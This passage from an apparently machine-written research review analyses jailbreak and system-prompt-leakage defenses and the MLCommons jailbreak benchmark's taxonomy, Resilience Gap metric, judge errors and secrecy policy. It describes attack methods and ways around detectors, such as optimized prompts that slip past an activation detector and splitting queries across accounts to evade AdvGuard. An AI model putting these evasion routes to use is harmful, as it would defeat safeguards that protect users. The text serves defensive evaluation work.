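| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new examples closed the gap on Llama 3 and Vicuna, but detection of the other families fell by about 6 or 7 percentage points. On Mistral, they did not help with SAA and ruined detection of everything else. Adding a missing family to a defense's data therefore doesn't always make the defense more general. A developer who added SAA examples because a benchmark included SAA could see the benchmark score rise while protection against other attacks fell.

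An older defense, a windowed perplexity filter, did better on this family. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1 percent limit, but it caught at most a quarter of attacks on average across the twelve families.

Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks that did not adapt to the detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a genetic search to optimize prompts against a simple activation detector. The detector blocked 89 percent of plain harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the 300 optimized prompts. In a separate test, it blocked only 30 of 700 prompts from searches against other defenses or no defense, so attacks hardly needed to adapt to this detector to get past it.

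### Near-perfect detection of unseen families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports far better transfer. Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to steal a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. Nayan, Ji and colleagues ran a leave-one-family-out test, removing each of four attack families in turn from both the training and validation data. AdvGuard caught 99.9 percent of the attacks in one unseen family and all of those in the other three, for a mean of 99.98 percent, with no false alarms.

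One of the four attacks paraphrases requests for the system prompt, another optimizes queries on a stand-in model, a third trains an attacking model with reinforcement learning, and the last mutates existing prompts. The method affects how many queries a detector that reads the text will catch. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard caught about 95 to 97 percent of the paraphrased requests, but only 57 percent of the optimized queries and 35 percent of those from the trained attacker.

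AdvGuard's main classifier never reads the text. It works in three steps:

1. Link each query to the most similar earlier query from the same user, if the two are similar enough.
2. Add up the similarities within each group of linked queries, and select any group with an unusually high total.
3. Have a neural network classify the group from the strength and arrangement of its links.

All four attacks send many similar queries, so they may look nearly alike to this classifier. The four families could then amount to one, as in the example of the split mechanisms. The test is good evidence that AdvGuard can handle new ways of generating queries, but we learn little from it about attacks that don't send many similar ones.

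The setup also made repetition more likely. For attacks that search on a stand-in model, Nayan and colleagues sent AdvGuard every candidate query, whereas a real attacker could keep those trials private and send only the best one. The classifier also does not assess a group until it contains 30 queries. Until then, AdvGuard relies on a separate classifier that, unlike the first, reads the text. On its own, this second classifier caught 69 percent of attacks in one set of tests and at least 95 percent in another.

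AdvGuard still did well when two of the attacks ran directly against it and could react to its refusals. These attacks recovered at least 73 percent of system prompts exactly without a defense and at most 1 percent with AdvGuard. Nayan and colleagues did not test an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts, which would keep the groups small. They acknowledge this option but argue it would make the attack more expensive.

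### Whether new attacks recombine old skills

Defenses would transfer more easily to new attack families if those families mostly reused old techniques. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that most new jailbreaks recombine skills from older ones, such as inventing a persona or breaking a request into harmless-looking parts. The paper analyzes 32 attack papers published over two years, using language models to extract the skills in each attack and then compressing those skills into a smaller dictionary. Most of the content of later attacks could be described as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Models trained on varied combinations of these skills also resisted unseen attacks better, including some multi-turn ones.

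If this is right, developers don't have to predict every future attack, and a benchmark should cover skills and their combinations instead of famous methods. But describing an attack doesn't mean a defense can stop it, and a dictionary with general enough entries could describe almost any prompt.

A detector that catches a template and one kind of suffix can still miss a template combined with a suffix, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they tested MTK. They gave it 850 harmful requests in SAA's template, with and without SAA's suffixes. On Llama 3, MTK caught 96.9 percent of the prompts without a suffix but only 0.7 percent of those with one. In the main test, it had caught 95.2 percent of GCG's suffix prompts. SAA's suffixes differ from GCG's, and the researchers did not optimize them again for the new requests, so many of these prompts might not have worked as jailbreaks. Even so,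 the result supports training on combinations, as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* recommends. It also means that a defense can fail on a new attack made entirely of familiar parts.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tries to make its training data varied by generating it with a language model. The developers write a constitution, a list of rules about what content is allowed or forbidden, with a focus on chemical weapons. The language model turns the rules into many example requests and answers, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train one classifier on this data to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the protected model writes them.

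People attacked an early version of Anthropic's classifier defense for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused far fewer and still blocked most of the automated jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests, but in a public challenge a few participants got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The human attackers could try anything they liked, so these results don't depend on how anyone sorted attacks into families. The narrow subject did affect the results, because a classifier for chemical weapons has much less to learn than one for every kind of harm.

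### When a taxonomy chooses the defenses

In most of these studies, the list of attacks affects only how good a defense looks, but in CASCADE, Luo and Han use it to decide which defenses to recommend. They sort 19 attacks into five subcategories, test them on undefended models, and keep the most successful ones as representatives. Two of the five representatives use suffixes prepared with another model's weights. A third tells the target model not to use refusal language, a fourth hides the request in a series of other questions or scenes, and the fifth has a language model rewrite and disguise the request. Persona templates are not represented because Luo and Han had already dropped them.

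A defense's score is the average proportion by which it reduces the success rates of the five representatives:

score = (1/5) × Σₐ (ASRₐ − ASR′ₐ) / ASRₐ

ASRₐ is the success rate of attack a without the defense, and ASR′ₐ is the success rate with the defense. Each representative counts equally, so a filter that stopped both suffix attacks and nothing else would score 40 percent. If Luo and Han had kept one attack for that subcategory instead of two, the same filter would score 25 percent.

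They choose combinations of defenses using this score, the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and the memory required. For systems with little memory, they recommend two input filters, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, which together reduced the representatives' success rates by 86.7 percent on average. Translation had no representative of its own because it was in the same subcategory as the attack that hides a request among others. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, WildGuard let about 80 percent of Bengali prompts through, and an earlier version of Prompt Guard let all of them through. The pair's high score is therefore weak evidence that these filters would stop translated requests.

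Luo and Han also tested whether their recommendations generalize. On two newer models, with mostly new requests from HarmBench, the recommended combinations still reduced success rates by 85 to 100 percent. But they used the same five attacks, so the test did not cover new attacks. They already had working versions of the other 14 attacks and could have held some of them out for this test. Luo and Han acknowledge that attacks chosen on undefended models may miss weaknesses in particular defenses, and that testing every attack against every defense would take too many resources.

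Combining defenses should make up for poor transfer if each one stops attacks that the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with a stack of six defenses that did not include the guard model. Based on how each defense did alone, they expected 47 percent of attacks to get past all six. When they attacked the whole stack directly, 57 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 65 percent against the best single defense. The stack also refused 82 percent of harmless requests. Luo and Han's combinations reduced usefulness much less, partly because the two had ruled out the most disruptive ones early, but nobody has tested these combinations against unfamiliar attacks in the same way.

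### What decides whether protection carries over

A defense usually works against a new attack if the attack doesn't change the feature the defense relies on. The guard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests relies on recognizing a harmful request, so it could handle new sentences around the request but not a new version of the request itself. AdvGuard relies on repetition, so it made little difference which program wrote the queries. Family names are a poor guide to which features an attack changes, because two attacks with the same name can change different features and two with different names can leave the same feature unchanged. Identifying what a defense relies on and then holding out every attack that changes it would be a more demanding test than removing one family at a time.

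The feature also has to separate attacks from harmless use with a false alarm rate that people will accept, which MTK often failed to do. Protection lasts only as long as changing the feature takes the attacker some effort. Replacing a gibberish suffix with fluent text takes little effort once someone has published a method. Stealing a system prompt without sending many similar queries may be harder, at least for an attacker who can't practice on a private copy. Getting a useful harmful answer that contains nothing harmful is harder still, which is a good reason to check answers as well as prompts, although an attacker can ask for the answer in code.

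## 2026: the MLCommons taxonomy and its undisclosed attack set

Developers can't fit a defense to attack prompts they have never seen. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and research institutions that builds AI benchmarks, therefore keeps the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark secret. It publishes the taxonomy it chose them from, so outsiders know which kinds of attack the benchmark contains but not the specific attacks.

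### From paired tests to a taxonomy

For version 0.5, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025, *AILuminate Security*) took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, MLCommons's existing safety benchmark, and sent them to 39 text systems, first plain and then with known jailbreaks applied. Every system did worse under attack, and the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89 to 60.07 percent. Two attacks had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. Because each attack counted equally, the weak ones made the average drop smaller, and Goel and colleagues concluded that the results depend critically on which attacks a benchmark includes.

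Version 0.7, from February 2026, was an attempt to make that choice less arbitrary. It contains a taxonomy and a method but no test results. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that famous jailbreaks, such as persona templates, crowd out less visible ones in informal collections, which encourages overfitting to familiar attacks. Without fixed categories, it is also hard to tell whether models have improved or the list of attacks has changed. They searched the literature from 2015 to 2025, sorted the attacks by how each one manipulates the prompt, and revised the categories until every attack fitted exactly one.

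Version 1.0, from October 2026, combines the paired tests with the taxonomy. The table shows the taxonomy's four families and eight categories, with the average share of unsafe answers each category produced. The categories divide further into seventeen types.

| Family | Category | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Small edits to a single prompt | 12–15% |
| Perturbation | Edits or triggers meant to work on many prompts | 12–15% |
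| Encoding abuse | Encodings and Unicode tricks | 12–15% |
| Encoding abuse | Wrappers and schemas (structured formats) | 32.8% |
| Overt carriers | Direct orders to ignore the rules | 12–15% |
| Overt carriers | Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Composition and ordering | Content framing and deception | Not scored |
| Composition and ordering | Prompts assembled from fragments or by search | – |

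(A dash means no figure given here.)

The categories are more informative than the families. For example, structured formats and Unicode tricks both count as encoding abuse, but structured formats produced more than twice as many unsafe answers. The rate for encodings may be low partly because some models could not read them, as Maple and colleagues also suggest.

Giving each attack a single type makes the counts consistent but works badly for combined attacks. JailbreakBench's mix of a template and a suffix seemed to work differently on different models, yet under this rule it would have a single "dominant" mechanism. The taxonomy also departs from its own principle that membership should depend only on what an observer can see in the prompt, because the two perturbation categories differ partly in whether a person made the edit by hand or a program searched for it. Damianakis and Psounis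 found the same mix of criteria when they mapped MLCommons's categories onto their own scheme, and they had to leave out the MLCommons category for optimization and search.

### What version 1.0 leaves out

Version 1.0 has twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories, but they cover at most twelve of its seventeen types. The taxonomy itself does not cover conversations, agents or images, and is much narrower than the 507 types in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. The 0.7 taxonomy also excludes translation, although MLCommons lists cross-language attacks among those in version 0.5.

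MLCommons has not found image inputs, conversations or agents to be safe. In version 0.5, Goel and colleagues tried two attacks on five systems that accept images, and the share of safe answers fell by 25 percentage points, a larger drop than for text. Conversations and agents need different scoring from single prompts, which are easier to repeat under identical conditions.

The attacks in version 1.0 are also static. Some of the methods normally query a model repeatedly to find a prompt that works on it. Here they query other models, and MLCommons sends the finished prompts to the systems under test. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a system resists an attacker who adapts to it, as Nasr and colleagues did to break most of the defenses they retested.

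### The Resilience Gap

The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the drop in the share of safe answers when MLCommons adds jailbreaks to the same requests:

Resilience Gap = safe share without attack − safe share under attack

In version 1.0, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, so the gap is

(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points

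These figures come from eight open-weight systems and 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Maple and colleagues picked the systems by a fixed rule based on recent downloads. For the requests, they ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on twelve systems and kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely but most had answered safely. Two reviewers then chose short, clear ones that would be easy to transform. The resulting requests leave room for an attack to produce more unsafe answers, so they are not a random sample of harmful requests.

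The average of 7.57 describes hardly any of the systems. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points

The attacks made the small systems much less safe but, on average, had no effect on the large ones. Gemma 4 31B counts as large but is right at the boundary of 31 billion parameters, so the results for each group are sensitive to how it is classified. Its gap was negative, and counting it as small would lower the small systems' mean gap to below 16 points. The difference between small and large systems also makes it hard to compare version 1.0 with the 19.8-point gap in version 0.5. Maple and colleagues warn against treating version 1.0's lower figure as progress, since the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

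A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. One that gave unsafe answers to 60 percent of requests both with and without a jailbreak would have a gap of zero. For this reason, MLCommons bases its grades on the share of unsafe answers under attack, compared with a reference system's share, and reports the gap alongside the grade.

The gap also varied widely between kinds of harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crime but fell from 20.31 to 17.67 percent for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all eleven kinds of harm were between about 15 and 23 percent. Maple and colleagues attribute the variation to models refusing some plainly stated requests very reliably, which leaves more refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The starting rates are uncertain, though, because with 24 requests and eight systems, 1.56 percent is three answers out of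 192.

### Systems that looked safer under attack

Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. No text system had done this overall in version 0.5. Some of the difference may be chance, because each system's baseline has so few answers that one percentage point is fewer than three of them.

Maple and colleagues offer several other explanations. The systems may really be robust, or they may have misunderstood the transformed requests. The judge may have misunderstood disguised answers. The systems may also have learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, whatever the prompts ask for. A model that does this will refuse some harmful requests written as jailbreaks that it would have answered if asked plainly, which is what a negative gap measures.

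Sending harmless requests in the same wrapping would help to separate these explanations. The tester would send each harmless request twice, once plainly and once in the jailbreak's format, and compare

refusals caused by the wrapping = refusal rate when wrapped − refusal rate when plain

If a system refuses 2 percent of plain harmless requests and 60 percent of wrapped ones, it is reacting mostly to the wrapping. A second test would put harmful requests in an unfamiliar wrapping. The explanations predict different results:

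| Explanation | Harmless request, familiar wrapping | Harmful request, unfamiliar wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses anything that looks like a known jailbreak | Refuses | May comply |
| The system can't read the transformed request | Gives an irrelevant answer | Complies if it can read the new format |
| The system recognizes the harmful request itself | Answers normally | Refuses |

Neither test would detect a judge that misreads disguised answers, so people would also have to read a sample of the answers. JailbreakBench's harmless requests would be suitable material. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future work.

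Claude v1.3 was already refusing role-play templates based on their appearance in 2023. Maple and colleagues expect developers to train more systems this way and think it may do little harm, since known jailbreak formats have few good uses. That is plausible for a notorious persona template, but less so for role-play in general or for structured formats, which novelists and programmers use every day. These were also the two most successful categories of attack. A defense that recognizes only familiar versions of them would score well on this benchmark but fail against new ones.

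### Attacks that the judge can't score

MLCommons ran twelve attacks but reports results for eleven. Before publication, Maple and colleagues found that their judge could not reliably score the only attack in the "content framing and deception" category, so they left it out. A system could therefore be highly vulnerable to this kind of deception without any effect on its score. Leaving the attack out was better than publishing a wrong number, but it means that which attacks count depends on what the judge can reliably score as well as on what the designers choose.

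The judge is a group of language models that works in stages. It checks whether the system refused, decodes the answer if necessary, and rates it from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, an answer that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

Maple and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 859 answers. The judge missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. The team preferred false alarms to missed harm, a trade-off that can be severe. Among the candidate judges for version 0.5, one missed 85 percent of unsafe answers but flagged almost no safe ones, while another missed only 11 percent but flagged three-quarters of the safe ones.

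The judge's 37.9 percent false-alarm rate can't apply to the whole benchmark. If it did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all answers even if every one had been safe, but it flagged only 11 percent without attacks and 19 percent with them. Its false-alarm rate must be lower on the benchmark's answers, perhaps because more of them are plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published results, and the judge's accuracy on the benchmark is unknown.

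This matters for the Resilience Gap because jailbreaks produce stranger answers, which are harder to judge. Suppose that 5 percent of answers were truly unsafe with or without an attack, and that the judge flagged all of them. If it also flagged about 6.4 percent of safe answers to plain requests and 14.4 percent of safe answers to jailbreaks, it would report 11.08 and 18.65 percent, the same averages as version 1.0. These error rates are invented, and the attacks probably had some real effect, but a moderate difference in false alarm rates could produce the entire average gap.

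The same problem arises across families of attack. In announcing the taxonomy, MLCommons (2026) said that overall accuracy can hide systematic blind spots and that testers should check a judge separately on each family. The lack of such checks was one reason version 0.7 had no results. Version 1.0 still reports only overall error rates, although its human labels cover about 86 answers for each of ten attacks, enough for a rough estimate per attack. The labels don't cover the two attacks that MLCommons added later. They are also less reliable than they could be, because nine people labeled the first 40 answers but only one person labeled the rest.

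*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. The first set has 400 answers to five attacks. The second has 330 answers to eight attacks and leaves out refusals, so it contains more borderline cases. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, and the HarmBench judge used its own classifier. JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3 and 95.2 percent. StrongREJECT came second and HarmBench third. JADES's designers also built the first set, but favoritism is a less likely explanation because JADES also led on the second.

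JailbreakBench's judge did much worse. On the second set, people counted 73 successful attacks among the 330 answers. From the accuracy and precision that Mu reports, the judge must have counted about 85, of which about 30 were failures, and missed 18 real successes. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the overall success rate comes out at 26 percent instead of 22. Within a single attack family, the errors might not cancel. With about 40 answers per attack, ten extra false alarms on one attack would raise its success rate by 25 percentage points.

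Mu set out to check whether the judges are consistent across attack families but reports totals for each set, not for each family. The ranking was similar on two sets with mostly different attacks, which is mildly reassuring about the choice of judge but doesn't show which attacks a given judge gets wrong.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Maple and colleagues want to keep developers from training on the prompts and attackers from using them. Misuse is a greater danger for open-weight models, because a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Because publication can't be undone, the team assessed each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They publish the taxonomy, the scoring rules, and each system's overall grade and gap, but withhold the names of the attacks, the prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge.

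Outsiders therefore can't rerun the benchmark or check that an attack works as its inventors intended. Authorized auditors can see the full records, but the only such review that Maple and colleagues mention so far is a member organization's review of the attack code. Everyone else has to trust MLCommons to find its own mistakes. MLCommons did report that Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems under test, helped to write the prompts for one attack and to choose settings for the others. No outsider could have discovered this overlap. The team estimates that removing the affected attack would not change Qwen's grade.

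Secrecy also limits what MLCommons can test. It left out closed models partly because their owners would receive the prompts and could keep them, so the benchmark doesn't cover the most widely used commercial systems. MLCommons also doesn't publish each system's results by attack category or kind of harm, because it can't yet give margins of error. Child-safety experts had said some of these results would help organizations that respond to abuse.

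The protection is also incomplete. For version 0.5, MLCommons privately described the attacks to the owners of the systems it tested, who are best placed to train against them. In version 1.0, every attack comes from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, and the requests come from AILuminate's public practice set. A developer could collect published examples of all seventeen types and train on those. The benchmark would have encouraged real progress if this training also stopped other attacks of the same types, but if the model only learned to recognize the examples, its score would rise without that broader resistance, and secrecy would not have prevented it.

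### Replacing the prompts

JailbreakBench took the opposite approach and published its prompts. Maple and colleagues object that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity, a finding they take from BenchRisk, a 2025 study of how benchmarks fail. Several people worked on both BenchRisk and the MLCommons benchmark, so the finding isn't independent support for secrecy. SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, offers a compromise. According to Maple and colleagues, it controls who can get its dataset and releases it in numbered versions. Researchers can then repeat one another's tests, although anyone with access could still train on the data.

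Another option is to publish the prompts and replace them often. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated this in four steps:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Run existing attacks on four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts.
3. Try the prompts on all four models and select the ones that work most widely.
4. Give the same selected prompts to every model under test.

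Running the process again with new attacks, new models or different random choices produces a fresh benchmark with little human work. Every model gets the same prompts, so results are easier to compare than when an attack adapts to each model. On ten models not used to build the benchmark, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for prompts picked at random from the same pool.

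Choosing the most successful prompts makes a test harder, but evidently not always better at showing which model is safer. Those prompts covered only 77.5 percent of the original requests and clearly separated 71 percent of the pairs of models, compared with 87 percent for the random selection. Zhang and colleagues got a better balance by picking the best prompts for each request in turn. These succeeded 73.3 percent of the time, covered every request and separated 84 percent of the pairs.

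The selection could also narrow the range of attacks. A cipher that the four small models can't read would fail on all of them and drop out, even if it worked on a much larger model. In the single-turn version, ciphers never enter the pool, because Zhang and colleagues used TAP, a set of persuasion techniques and two other automated methods, all of which produce readable prompts. A developer who trains on one edition won't have seen the next edition's prompts, but will have seen others written by the same methods.

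New prompts can therefore expose a model that has memorized the old ones, but detecting overfitting to a family of attacks requires attacks from outside that family. Zhang and colleagues' process can add new methods as researchers publish them, and MLCommons plans to add more attacks in version 1.1. But MLCommons doesn't invent attacks for its benchmark, so a well-read developer could have prepared for every attack in it, even those in the undisclosed set.
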